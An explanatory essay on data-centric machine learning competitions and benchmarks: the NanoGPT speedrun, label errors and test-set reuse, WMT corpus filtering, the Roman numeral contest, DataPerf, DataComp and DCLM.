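The speedrun's ideas have a mixed record at larger sizes. Jordan acknowledges that some probably will not scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network. But Jordan scaled the October 2024 recipe up to 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times the contest's size, and matched the larger GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, for $233. Karpathy's reproduction had cost $576. In January 2026, Karpathy reported training a model of GPT-2 quality for about $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019, and said that many of his latest improvements came from the speedrun's code (quoted in Willison 2026). Better hardware also contributed to that 600-fold drop.

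Another innovation on Gundlach and colleagues' list is Chinchilla, a 2022 result from DeepMind showing that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. By the 6ND formula, a model with a quarter of the parameters can be trained on four times as many tokens with the same compute. That trade requires four times as much useful text, so it would have looked much less valuable in a contest with a small frozen dataset.

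The scaling argument also hardly applies to the factory with 500 photographs, which has no larger training run to plan. But for a developer who expects to increase compute a hundredfold, a recipe that keeps working at that scale may be more useful than a cleaner dataset now, especially if everyone can improve the data later.

### When scores stop separating the methods

A common task is useful only while better methods get better results on it. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the speedrun format to models that learn from linked database tables. The reference code took 41 minutes and 20 seconds to pass a target of 0.816 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The record run reached 0.871 by its first scheduled check, after 100 updates and just over five minutes. A recipe that needed only 50 updates would get no credit for being faster, because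 the clock stops only at a check.

Organizers can check more often or raise the target, though a new target makes old results harder to compare with new ones. They may also mistake a pause in progress for saturation. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, with a long list of optimizations already in place. It then fell by a fifth in three months.

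### Wrong labels in the test set

Test sets contain mistakes as well. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten popular datasets of images, text and audio for wrong labels. An algorithm flagged examples whose labels conflicted with a trained model's predictions. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them for the two largest datasets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it, and about half of the flagged labels were wrong by that standard.

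On average, at least 3.3% of the test labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, which contains doodles. In ImageNet's validation set it was 5.8%, or 2,916 images. Experts who checked 1,000 images that the algorithm had not flagged found problems in 16% of them, which suggests a true rate closer to 20%. More than half of these problems were photographs that showed two of the categories at once, so they were more often ambiguous than plainly mislabeled.

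Correcting the test labels barely changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models on the full test set, but it did change the ranking on the 1,428 images where the workers agreed on a different label. On these images, Northcutt and colleagues ranked NASNet, a large network, first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. The likely reason is that large models are better at learning the labellers' habitual mistakes, which raises their score wherever the test set contains the same mistakes.

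Northcutt and colleagues tested how many such images it takes to affect a whole test set. They randomly removed correctly labelled images, which raised the share of originally mislabelled ones from 2.9% in the full set. When that share reached about 9%, ResNet-18 scored higher on the corrected labels than ResNet-50, a larger model of the same family. ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original labels, so a team relying on them would have chosen the less accurate model.

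The way the researchers selected the images may exaggerate NASNet's fall. The algorithm used ResNet-50's predictions to find suspicious ImageNet labels, and the 1,428 images are those where the workers agreed with the label the algorithm suggested. Models whose predictions resemble ResNet-50's therefore have an advantage on these images, but that does not explain why ResNet-18 beat ResNet-50 itself.

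These results support the usual practice of choosing models by their test score on carefully curated public benchmarks. They are more worrying for a company whose own test set has 10% or more wrong labels, which is plausible given the 12% in Ng's rule of thumb. Such a company should correct its test labels before comparing models.

### Reusing the same test set

Thousands of researchers have tuned models against ImageNet's validation photographs, so the scores could partly reflect adaptation to those images. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new set of 10,000 images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took photographs of a similar period from Flickr, the original source, and had crowd workers check them using the original instructions. They also built a new set of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark.

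Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance could not explain this, since with 10,000 images the sampling error is at most about one point. But the order of the models hardly changed. The former leader came third on the new set, the model in fourth place came first, and AlexNet was 64th on both. The following line fits the ImageNet results well:

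new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old set came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. Later models lost slightly less accuracy on the new set than earlier ones, even though they had been through more rounds of tuning. If researchers had mainly been fitting their models to the old images, the later models should have lost the most.

Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were probably a little harder. When they selected only the easiest candidate images, the models were almost as accurate as they had been on the original ones. The findings were encouraging for model-centric research, because a decade of comparisons had identified the better models. The scores themselves were less trustworthy, since a small difference in how people select test images could change them by as much as five years of progress had.

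An image benchmark from the 2010s cannot settle the question for newer contests. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun, calls the speedrun a fascinating model of algorithmic progress but says that it suffers from benchmark hacking. Some of the records in Brunborg's list support this. One saved a quarter of a second by ruling out impossible tokens during validation, which affects only the scoring. Another saved half a second by tightening a limit on the number of documents to match FineWeb. Accidentally memorizing the validation set is a smaller danger, because the set has more than ten million tokens, but recipes can still come to suit FineWeb in particular. Scoring every record on fresh text from another source would show how much this has happened.

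### What frozen training data hides

The fixes for test sets don't change the training data. If leaderboard scores stop improving, the recipes may be close to the best possible, or the training data may be limiting all of them, and the scores look the same in both cases. At Ng's steel plant, months of tuning on inconsistent labels produced no improvement, which could easily have been mistaken for proof that the task was too hard.

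A rising score can also mislead. The leading recipe may rank first because it tolerates label noise, as in the interacting version of the invented grid, and could lose its lead on cleaner data. No contest entry can reveal this, because the rules forbid changing the data. They rule out even a quick check, such as training the same recipe on half of the examples to see how much accuracy it loses.

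## The first data competitions: Roman numerals and DataPerf

Competitions that fix the model and let entrants change the data began slightly before Ng's campaign. In 2018 WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, added a task on filtering parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations. Ng's Roman numerals contest followed in 2021. In 2023 the industry group MLCommons ran DataPerf, a set of contests about choosing, cleaning and buying training data.

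### Filtering translated sentences

Koehn, Khayrallah and colleagues (2018) describe the WMT task in *Findings of the WMT 2018 Shared Task on Parallel Corpus Filtering*. They supplied a raw pool of German–English sentence pairs from Paracrawl, a project that collects translated text from the web. The pool held about a billion English words, but only about 23% of the pairs were acceptable. In 41% the two sentences did not correspond, and in another 20% both were in the same language.

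Contestants submitted a file with a score for each pair, with higher scores for better pairs. The organizers selected the highest-scoring pairs up to a total of 10 million English words, then made a second selection of 100 million. On each selection they trained two translation systems with fixed settings. Moses is a statistical system that translates phrase by phrase, and Marian is a neural network. Each submission required four training runs, the longest of which took about two days.

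The score was BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and short phrases a machine translation shares with a human one. The organizers averaged it over six test sets, covering news, TED talks, European Union law, medicines, blog posts and software text. They announced only the news set in advance, so that contestants would select good translations in general rather than sentences that resembled news. They also checked the test sets for contamination (overlap with the training data) and dropped a seventh set because the pool contained it.

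Seventeen organizations submitted 44 entries. Microsoft's entry came first in three of the four settings and third in the other. *Dual Conditional Cross-Entropy Filtering of Noisy Parallel Corpora* (Junczys-Dowmunt, 2018) explains how it scored a sentence pair.

A language-identification program first threw out every pair that was not German on one side and English on the other, which removed nearly 70% of the pool. Junczys-Dowmunt then used two translation models, one for each direction, trained on a million clean pairs. Each model gives a loss for the pair, calculated like the speedrun's loss but per word of the translation. If H₁ is the loss from German to English and H₂ the loss from English to German, then

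score = exp(−(|H₁ − H₂| + ½(H₁ + H₂)))

A good translation is fairly predictable in both directions, so both losses are low and close together. Losses of 2 and 2 give a score of 0.135, while losses of 1 and 3, which have the same average, give 0.018. Lowering the score for a gap between the losses penalizes pairs where, for instance, one sentence leaves out half of the other's content. Junczys-Dowmunt also lowered the score of English sentences that looked more like the raw pool than like clean news text.

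On a news test from 2016, the neural system scored 16.2 when trained on 100 million words chosen at random, 26.6 when the random pairs had passed the language check, and 36.0 with the full method. It scored 33.9 when trained on WMT's own clean data, so a good selection from a dirty pool could beat a clean corpus. The parts of the method depended on each other. Without the language check, the score fell to 15.4, below random selection, probably because a sentence copied unchanged looks like a very faithful translation.

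A dataset could do well with one frozen system and poorly with the other. One selection of 10 million words by the US Air Force Research Laboratory scored 21.9 with Moses, within three points of the best entry. With Marian it scored 13.8, less than half of the winning 28.6, a weakness that testing with Moses alone would have missed.

Later rounds moved to languages with less translated text. The 2019 round covered Nepali and Sinhala (Koehn, Guzmán and colleagues, 2019, *Findings of the WMT 2019 Shared Task on Parallel Corpus Filtering*). The 2023 round covered Estonian and Lithuanian, and contestants could also work on earlier steps, such as matching sentences with their translations (Sloto, Thompson and colleagues, 2023, *Findings of the WMT 2023 Shared Task on Parallel Data Curation*).

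### The Roman numeral contest

Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI and Landing AI ran the Data-Centric AI Competition from 17 June to 4 September 2021, according to Analytics India Magazine (2021). The task was to recognize handwritten Roman numerals from 1 to 10. Contestants submitted a dataset of up to 10,000 images, which they had divided into training and validation sets. The organizers trained the same network on every submission and measured its accuracy on a hidden test set of 2,420 images.

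The network was a cut-down ResNet50, a 50-layer image model with residual connections. According to *A Data-Centric Approach for Training Deep Neural Networks with Less Data* (Motamedi, Sakharnykh and Kaldewey, 2021), the organizers kept only the first group of layers, about ten in all, and shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels. They trained the network for 100 passes through the dataset, in batches of eight images, and used the version with the best validation accuracy as the final model. Because contestants also chose the validation images, they influenced which version the organizers tested.

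Contestants almost certainly received 2,880 images, which Motamedi and colleagues break down as 2,067 for training and 813 for validation. DeepLearning.AI gives the total as 1,500 in its introductions to the winners' own accounts, a series titled *How I Won the First Data-centric AI Competition* (with "We" for teams). But the third-placed team also counted 2,880, and the winner, Divakar Roy, remembers about 2,900. Another contestant, Mukherjee, found at least 157 training images for each of the ten numerals in *preparing a Roman MNIST*, which makes more than 1,500 without the validation images. Everyone also received a "label book" of 52 representative images for checking a model before submitting.

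Some of the supplied images were pure noise, some were in the wrong folder, and one showed a heart. Contestants could delete, relabel or alter the images, or write new numerals. Analytics Drift reports a limit of five submissions a day.

Trained on the supplied data, the model reached 64.4% accuracy. Mazumder and colleagues report 85.8% for the best entry and 90.2% for humans, so the best entry closed more than four-fifths of the gap without changing the model. Ng's letter *Congrats to the Data-Centric Competition Winners!* reports 2,458 submissions from 489 individuals and teams.

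Ng's letter also gives higher scores for the top three, from 86.034% to 86.405%. The third-placed team reports 85.45% on the leaderboard, so the organizers seem to have scored the same entries twice. They may have retrained the finalists' networks, which would shift the results a little. The difference is less than one point and does not affect the overall result, but it is larger than the gaps between the winners, whose scores in the letter span about nine test images.

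Bescond, one of the prize-winners, used the leaderboard to work out the size of the hidden test set. He noticed that every published score had to be a whole number of correct answers divided by the number of images (the baseline, for example, is 1,560 out of 2,420). He decided that the label book's 52 images were too few to represent such a large test set and added them to his training data.

### How the winners built their datasets

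The organizers gave prizes both for accuracy and for innovation. Roy, who won first prize for accuracy, spent most of his effort on making new images out of old ones:

1. He corrected wrong labels by eye and separated each numeral from its background. This left him with a set of clean numerals and a set of empty, noisy backgrounds.
2. He cropped the numerals tightly and distorted them by bending, stretching and slanting them. He also varied the grey edges of the strokes to imitate different pressures of the pen.
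3. He pasted the numerals back onto backgrounds. Most went onto their own, but for the noisiest images he combined numerals with backgrounds from other pictures, which he also rotated and flipped. With N numerals and N backgrounds, this gives up to N² combinations.
4. He used a larger pretrained network to convert each picture into a list of numbers that describes its shape, so that similar pictures have similar lists. This let him remove altered copies that were nearly identical and choose a varied validation set.
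5. He looked through the pasted images and discarded any that had become ambiguous.

Kuan won an innovation prize for a method he calls Data Boosting. After fixing labels, he generated about a million altered copies of the training images as a candidate pool. He then trained the contest's network. For each validation image it got wrong, he used a pretrained network to find the most similar copies in the pool and added them to the training set. He retrained and repeated the process until he reached 10,000 images.

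This automates the data collection in Ng's error-analysis loop and carries the same risk of overfitting to the validation images. Kuan points out that the pool could equally contain real photographs. His plots showed that the supplied training and validation images were distributed differently, so he suggested reshuffling them before starting.

The third-placed team, Synaptic-AnN, was two students who collected new handwriting. They cut the supplied images to 2,613, asked friends and family to write 4,353 more numerals, and then made altered copies with settings that other researchers had tuned for photographs of house numbers. A vote among five networks flagged images as too ambiguous to keep, and people checked the flagged images.

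The students also imitated the handwriting in the label book because they assumed the organizers had taken it from the hidden test set. This was a sensible way to win, but it tailored the dataset to one test and would be less useful to a postal service that wanted to read Roman numerals.

### Why cleaning the labels was not enough

The best results came from selecting and augmenting data, although Mazumder and colleagues had expected contestants to find and repair the labelling errors. Successful contestants generally picked good seed images, made altered copies, trained a model, and looked for groups of similar mistakes to work on next.

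Three teams published their scores from several stages, which gives a rough idea of how much cleaning helped. Innotescus, a company that makes tools for managing image data, came second for accuracy. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (*Augment & Valuate*, 2021) received an honorable mention, and Motamedi and colleagues won an innovation prize.

| Entry | Supplied data | After cleaning | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
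| Lee and colleagues | 64.5% | 67.6% | 84.7% |
| Motamedi and colleagues | 64% | 69% | 84% |
| Innotescus | 64.4% | 73.1% | about 86% |

Cleaning accounted for 15% to 40% of the total gain, depending on how the team did it. Lee and colleagues began with an automatic method that estimates how much each training image helps or harms predictions on the label book, and deleted only the most harmful images. Innotescus corrected labels by hand and wrote rules for ambiguous cases. For example, two slanted strokes counted as II if there was a clear gap between them and as V if there was not. This approach is close to what Ng recommends, and it gained 8.6 points while shrinking the dataset by 22%. His advice on consistent labels therefore worked, but it was not enough on its own to win a prize.

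The rest came mostly from additional images. Lee and colleagues raised accuracy from 67.6% to 75.2% by adding randomly altered copies, and to 81.0% when an algorithm chose the alterations. Motamedi and colleagues raised theirs from 69% to 83% by gathering new handwriting and printed numerals. They then gained one more point with their most elaborate step, adding 1,226 images from a generative network trained to draw numerals the classifier would get wrong.

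The contest's rules favoured this kind of work. Contestants received 2,880 images and could submit up to 10,000, so they could add thousands more. The fixed training code also didn't make altered copies of the images, which is a standard training step, so part of the contestants' gain came from doing that step themselves. A team allowed to change the code could have got some of the same benefit by adding a few lines.

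Compute also grew with dataset size, because the network made 100 passes over every dataset. With batches of eight, the 2,067 supplied training images gave about 26,000 updates, while the final 9,455 images of Motamedi and colleagues gave about 118,000. Some of the advantage of large datasets may come from these extra updates, though the network behind the 64.4% baseline was probably trained enough, since it already classified 95% of its training images correctly.

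It is also impossible to separate the effects of cleaning and augmentation using these figures, because all three teams cleaned their data first and none reports a score for augmentation without cleaning. Augmentation would probably have helped less on the raw data, since altering a mislabelled image produces another mislabelled image.

Adding training images sometimes lowered accuracy. Innotescus moved 800 images from validation to training and lost about 1.5 points on the test. Bescond added about 80 difficult examples that he had first left out, and his accuracy fell as well. Another contestant had noticed that shrinking an image to 32 by 32 pixels could turn a clear III into something like a II, so images that would help a network with higher-resolution input could hurt this one.

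*DataCLUE* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) is a language version of the contest. Contestants improve a dataset of Chinese customer messages in 118 categories, where more than a third of the training labels may be wrong. The fixed model is a small three-layer language model that takes about four minutes to run. Its baseline score is 72.78 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Deleting the 100 most suspicious examples raised the score to 73.32. Adding each category's written definition to the training data, with many slightly altered copies, raised it to 78.22. Paying annotators to recheck 2,000 randomly chosen messages brought no improvement, while rechecking the 2,000 most suspicious ones added 1.28 points for about $120. As with the numerals, adding good examples helped more than repairing bad ones, and repairs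 helped only when an algorithm found the errors first.

### DataPerf

DataPerf grew out of the numeral contest. Training a network on thousands of submissions had taken a lot of computation, so the organizers let contestants test their ideas offline and, in several tasks, used a fixed model that needed very little. In the speech and cleaning tasks, a large pretrained network first converts every clip or photograph into a list of numbers, and only a small classifier learns from the contestants' data. The results of these tasks therefore show how to choose examples for the last step of learning, and may not carry over to data for training a whole network.

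The suite has five tasks. One collects prompts that make image generators produce harmful pictures and involves no training data. Each of the other four isolates one part of data work. The table lists the winning scores that MLCommons announced, next to the best available baseline.

| Task | Measure | Baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection for speech | F1, higher is better | 42.23 | 46.76 |
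| Selection for vision | F1, higher is better | none independent of the entries | 81.00 |
| Label cleaning | Share of images inspected, lower is better | 15.54% | 11.58% |
| Data purchase | Accuracy, higher is better | 75.1% | 76.45% |

**Selection for speech.** Contestants chose clips for training a system that recognizes five spoken words, such as "restaurant" or "job" in English. For each of three languages (English, Portuguese and Indonesian), they submitted one list of at most 25 clips and another of at most 60. The pools they chose from ranged from about 2,200 clips in Indonesian to about 14,000 in English. A program had cut the clips out of longer recordings, so some contained only part of a word, like "weathe-" for "weather". The pretrained network, the small classifiers and all their settings were fixed. The score was F1 averaged over the five words and an "unknown" category, and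 then over the languages.

The baseline tried different subsets and kept the one that did best in cross-validation (training on part of the data and testing on the rest). The winner was Cleanlab, a company whose chief scientist, Jonas Mueller, co-wrote the study of label errors in test sets and the DataPerf paper. Cleanlab's method trains models on part of the pool, uses them to predict the labels of the remaining clips, and rejects clips whose given label looks unlikely. A score of 46.76 is still poor for a voice assistant, as one might expect from 25 or 60 examples. Going from 25 to 60 clips raised the method's score from 0.47 to 0.57 in Portuguese, but in English it stayed at 0.49.

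**Selection for vision.** Contestants received some positive examples of cupcakes, hawks and sushi, and submitted a training set for a classifier of each, chosen from Open Images, a large public collection. The classifiers and the test images were fixed, and the score was the average F1 over the three classifiers.

Paolo Climaco, a doctoral student at the University of Bonn, won with a score of 81.00, and the runners-up scored 78.98 and 78.06. A sushi classifier also needs pictures of things that are not sushi, and Climaco chose these by farthest point sampling. This method repeatedly adds the image that differs most from those already chosen, so that a small set covers a wide range of pictures. He then used cross-validation to pick the best of several such sets.

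The DataPerf paper lists three baselines for the vision selection task, with scores of 0.81, 0.79 and 0.78. Their methods and scores match those of the three prize-winners, which can give the impression that nobody beat the baselines. One of the two speech baselines, which uses Cleanlab's method and averages 0.47, also matches a winning entry. The organizers probably adopted the winning entries as starting points for later contestants. The vision task therefore has no independent baseline, not even a random selection, so it is unclear from the winning score how much careful selection helped. In both selection tasks, contestants submit only a list that suits one particular pool, and Mazumder and colleagues planned a further division to test algorithms on a hidden training set.

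In the label-cleaning task, some of the training images had wrong labels, and checking labels costs money. Contestants wrote a program that ranked the images by how urgently somebody should check them. The organizers ran it on hidden datasets, correcting the labels in the ranked order and retraining a fixed classifier after each correction. They stopped when the classifier reached 95% of the accuracy it achieves with fully clean labels. If its clean-label accuracy is 90%, the target is 85.5%. The score was the share of images they had to check.

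Checking images in random order required checking 51.75% of them. The best baseline, DataScope, needed 15.54%. It approximates each image's Shapley value, the average change in performance from adding that image to every subset of the others. An exact calculation is impractical because N images have 2ᴺ subsets. The winning team, from the company Akridata, needed 11.58%. Its method combined Shapley values with a check for class imbalance and a search for misclassified images, and updated the ranking over several rounds.

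In a set of 1,000 images, this means checking about 116 with Akridata's method, 155 with DataScope and 518 in random order. Most of the saving therefore comes from using any good ranking, and the winner cut the remaining work by a quarter. The organizers had created some of the errors by flipping labels at random, and these errors are probably easier to detect than the consistent mistakes of a confused labeller.

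In the data purchase competition, contestants had a fixed budget and decided how many examples to buy from each of several sellers. As in real data markets, they could not inspect all the data before buying it. They received five examples from each seller, summary statistics, a price list and the full evaluation set. The organizers then bought the data, trained a fixed classifier on it and measured the classifier's accuracy.

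Buying at random from all the sellers gave an average accuracy of 75.1% over five such markets, while spending the whole budget on one randomly chosen seller gave 71.3%. Two entries shared the prize. Feiyang Kang of Virginia Tech reached 76.17% by choosing purchases whose statistical profile matched the evaluation data. A team from Columbia University reached 76.45% by using repeated submissions to search for the best single seller. MLCommons describes the Columbia result as 7.92% better than the baseline, but it is only about 1.3 points better than buying at random from all the sellers, if both averages cover the same five markets.

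## Data competitions for large models: DataComp, DCLM and DCVLR

DataPerf's contestants chose examples for small classifiers, but by 2023 the most capable models were learning from billions of web pages and captioned images. Researchers could not tell which of these web-scale datasets was best because they had tested them with different models and different amounts of compute. For example, Gadre and colleagues list ImageNet scores of 73.1%, 78.0% and 78.5% for three models trained on LAION-2B, and 75.5% for a model that OpenAI trained on a private set of 400 million image-caption pairs. The two LAION-2B models that scored higher than OpenAI's were larger and used six and nine times as much compute. The third, which had the same architecture and compute as OpenAI's model, scored 2.4 points lower.

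Three competitions compare datasets by putting each one through the same training recipe. DataComp (2023) covers images with captions, and DCLM (2024) covers text. Both train a model from scratch on each dataset. DCVLR (2025) instead gives an already trained model a small amount of extra training.

### DataComp's pool and scales

DataComp's fixed model is CLIP, a design from OpenAI that learns to match pictures with captions. It has two networks, called encoders, which turn an image and a caption into lists of numbers that the computer can compare. Training takes a batch of B pairs and computes for each image i

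share = exp(sᵢᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢ_B))

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and caption j. It then adjusts the model to push this share towards 1, and does the same for each caption against all the images. In a batch of two, an image with a similarity of 3 to its own caption and 1 to the other has a share of 0.88. If the caption is a file name or an advertising slogan, training still pushes the model to match it to the picture, which is why bad pairs do harm.

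All of DataComp's ImageNet scores measure zero-shot classification, in which a trained CLIP model sorts photographs into categories it was not trained on. The model compares each photograph with the names of the 1,000 ImageNet categories and picks the closest match.

Gadre and colleagues built their candidate pool from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They extracted about 88 billion distinct pairs of image URLs and captions, tried to download 40 billion of the images and got 16.8 billion. Removing obscene or otherwise unsafe material left 13.6 billion, and removing near copies of test images left 13.1 billion. The final pool is a random sample of 12.8 billion of these, with faces blurred.

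Contestants choose the size of their training set, but the size of the pool is fixed. Gadre and colleagues reason that anyone can make a dataset smaller, while the number of pairs available for collection is a real limit. The contest comes in four scales:

| Scale | Image encoder | Pool size, and examples seen in training | Compute (multiply-add operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | ViT-B/32 | 12.8 million | 9.5 × 10¹⁶ |
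| Medium | ViT-B/32 | 128 million | 9.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Large | ViT-B/16 | 1.28 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Xlarge | ViT-L/14 | 12.8 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ |

ViT stands for Vision Transformer. Further down the table, the encoders are larger and divide the image into smaller patches. A small run took four hours on one A100, an Nvidia chip older than the H100. An xlarge run took 81 hours on 512 A100s, or about 41,000 chip-hours, which few university groups can afford.

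Contestants in the filtering track submit a list of identifiers from the pool. In the other track, Bring Your Own Data, they may use any source that does not contain test images. In both tracks, they train CLIP with the organizers' code, and the score is the average over 38 test sets. These cover everyday photographs, satellite images, tissue samples and retrieval tasks, in which the model must find the right caption for a picture or the right picture for a caption.

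### How DataComp's best dataset beat OpenAI's

Gadre and colleagues ran over three hundred experiments of their own so that contestants would have baselines to beat. These are the main results at the xlarge scale, with all scores out of 100:

| Training set | Pairs | ImageNet | Average of 38 test sets | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 12.8 billion | 72.3 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| LAION-2B's filtering rule | 1.3 billion | 75.5 | 63.6 | 62.0 |
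| Top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 76.4 | 65.0 | 58.8 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score and similar to ImageNet | 1.4 billion | 79.2 | 66.3 | 60.8 |

The CLIP score of a pair is the similarity between the image and its caption, as computed by an existing CLIP model, here one of OpenAI's. Keeping the top 30% removes most pairs in which the caption has little to do with the picture. The last row adds a filter on the images. Gadre and colleagues sorted the pool into 100,000 groups of similar pictures, found the nearest group for every ImageNet training photograph, and kept only the pictures in those groups.

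That last set is DataComp-1B, which the first section compared with LAION-2B. The ViT-L/14 model trained on it scored 79.2%, 3.7 points above OpenAI's 75.5% with the same compute. It also slightly beat the model trained on LAION-2B, which scored 78.5% with nine times the compute.

The improvement came from the choice of filter, not from training on fewer pairs alone. When Gadre and colleagues chose smaller subsets at random, results stayed about the same or got worse. The source of the pairs also mattered little. At the large scale, LAION's filtering rule gave 55.3% on ImageNet when they applied it to their own pool, and the same number of pairs from LAION-2B gave 55.7%.

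However, a model trained on DataComp-1B beat one trained on the whole pool by 6.9 points on ImageNet but by only 4.2 points on average across the 38 test sets. A larger gain on ImageNet is to be expected, because the filter looks for pictures that resemble ImageNet's. The rules allow contestants to use a test's category names and training images, but not its test images. On retrieval, where ImageNet's categories are less relevant, LAION's simpler filter did better.

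Also, at the large scale, adding four public datasets to the CLIP-filtered part of the pool raised ImageNet accuracy by 4.3 points. At the xlarge scale, adding 109 million image-text pairs from outside the pool, less than 1% of the pool's size, raised accuracy by up to 1.2 points.

The filter behind DataComp-1B depends on OpenAI's model, which was trained on the private data that DataComp-1B then outperformed. Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, point out that this mixes the benefit of selecting good data with the benefit of reusing what another model has already learned. The comparison also doesn't count the examples that OpenAI's model was trained on.

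They tested whether a model could do the filtering without such help. Their CLIP model first trains on the whole pool. It then scores every pair, and the top 30% or 40% get double weight in the next round of training. The other pairs stay in the pool so that difficult but useful ones can be selected later, when the model is better at telling them from noise. On DataComp's small pool, with eight times the usual training, this did better than both training on everything and training on the pairs that OpenAI's CLIP selected. The method doesn't fit neatly into the contest's format, because the data changes while the model learns, but the result suggests that filtering is useful in itself.

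DataComp distributes web addresses instead of images, and when Nicolicioiu and colleagues downloaded the small pool, only 11.49 million of its 12.8 million images were still available. A new entry therefore starts with about 10% fewer images than one from 2023, so its score is not strictly comparable with older ones.

Newer filters outperform those in the 2023 table. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) names Data Filtering Networks, a CLIP model fine-tuned to judge image-text pairs, as the strongest baseline at DataComp's medium scale. The paper's own filter beats it on 19 of the 38 test sets but loses on those related to ImageNet, on which Data Filtering Networks had received extra training.

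Some researchers now rewrite captions as well as selecting pairs. In *HQ-CLIP* (2025), a larger vision-language model improves the text. A model trained on 150 million of the resulting pairs slightly beats one trained on 2 billion pairs from Data Filtering Networks at retrieval (52.5% against 51.9% on one test and 77.9% against 77.3% on another). *HQ-CLIP* also introduces its own training framework, so the data may not account for all of the improvement.

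### From raw text to a DCLM score

DCLM applies DataComp's design to language models. Its full pool holds 240 trillion tokens from 200 billion web documents, all the text that Li and colleagues could extract from Common Crawl's archives up to the end of 2022. They stopped there partly to keep out text written by language models. Contestants choose one of five scales, each with its own random part of the pool:

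| Scale | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | H100 hours | Pool (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 412 million | 8.2 billion | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 26 | 469 billion |
| 1B-1x | 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 240 | 1.64 trillion |
| 3B-1x | 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 9.4 × 10²⁰ | 740 | 3.18 trillion |
| 7B-1x | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 3,700 | 7.85 trillion |
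| 7B-2x | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 1.1 × 10²² | 7,300 | 15.7 trillion |

The number of training tokens is 20 for every parameter, which is roughly the best ratio according to the Chinchilla research. The "2x" scale doubles it to 40. For the smallest scale this gives 20 × 412 million ≈ 8.2 billion tokens, and the compute is

6 × (4.12 × 10⁸) × (8.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.0 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Each pool is about 57 times as large as its training run, so a contestant can discard about 98% of the pool before any text has to be repeated in training. If contestants could pair the largest pool with the smallest model, they could keep less than 0.1% of the text, and a filter that strict could not supply the trillions of tokens that a commercial model needs.

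Suppose a contestant enters the filtering track at the smallest scale and copies the steps that worked best for Li and colleagues.

1. The contestant downloads the 469-billion-token pool. The organizers have already extracted the text from the web pages, but contestants may redo this step. It is worth some care. At the 1B-1x scale, a good extraction program scored more than 3 points higher than the ready-made text files that Common Crawl supplies, which are full of menus and copyright notices.
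2. Simple rules remove spam, error messages and text in other languages.
3. A program looks for passages that have already appeared elsewhere in the pool and deletes the repeats.
4. A small classifier gives each remaining document a quality score, and the contestant keeps the top 10%.
5. The organizers' script splits the result into tokens and shuffles it.
6. The organizers' code trains a 24-layer Transformer on 8.2 billion tokens, with the learning rate and everything else fixed. This is about 7,800 updates of roughly a million tokens each.
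7. The contestant runs the trained model on 53 tests with the standard evaluation code and submits the results to the leaderboard.

Li and colleagues ran these steps on the full pool to produce DCLM-Baseline, a dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the pool. The same share of the smallest pool would be about 7.4 billion tokens, nearly enough for the 8.2-billion-token run without repeating data.

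In the mixing track, contestants may add text from outside the pool, such as Wikipedia or their own web crawl. Even in the filtering track, they may use models trained on outside data to grade or paraphrase documents, as long as this doesn't add text the models have memorized.

The 53 tests produce three main scores. One is accuracy on MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions in 57 subjects with four options each. The other two, called CORE and EXTENDED, average 22 of the tests and all 53. For these averages, the accuracy on each test is first rescaled:

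centred accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

A model that gets 62.5% on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%, has a centred accuracy of 0.5, which Li and colleagues write as 50. They designed CORE for small models. At 1.4 billion parameters, every model scores about 25% on MMLU in DCLM's format, the same as guessing, so contestants at the two smallest scales can learn almost nothing from MMLU.

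The shared training recipe also allowed a fair comparison of older public datasets. At the 7B-1x scale, the CORE scores were 34.2 for C4, 35.0 for Dolma, 35.3 for RedPajama and 36.9 for RefinedWeb. Dolma and RedPajama include hand-picked sources such as Wikipedia, while RefinedWeb consists only of filtered web text.

### Model-based filtering

Model-based filtering means using one trained model to decide which documents another model will learn from. Filtering by CLIP score does this for images. For text, Li and colleagues compared several methods at the 1B-1x scale, including these:

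| Filter | CORE |
|---|---|
| Rules and deduplication only | 27.5 |
| Keep pages on sites with many important incoming links (PageRank) | 26.1 |
| Remove documents with similar meanings | 27.1 |
| Ask a language model whether each document is suitable for training | 28.6 |
| Keep text that a small language model finds predictable | 29.0 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

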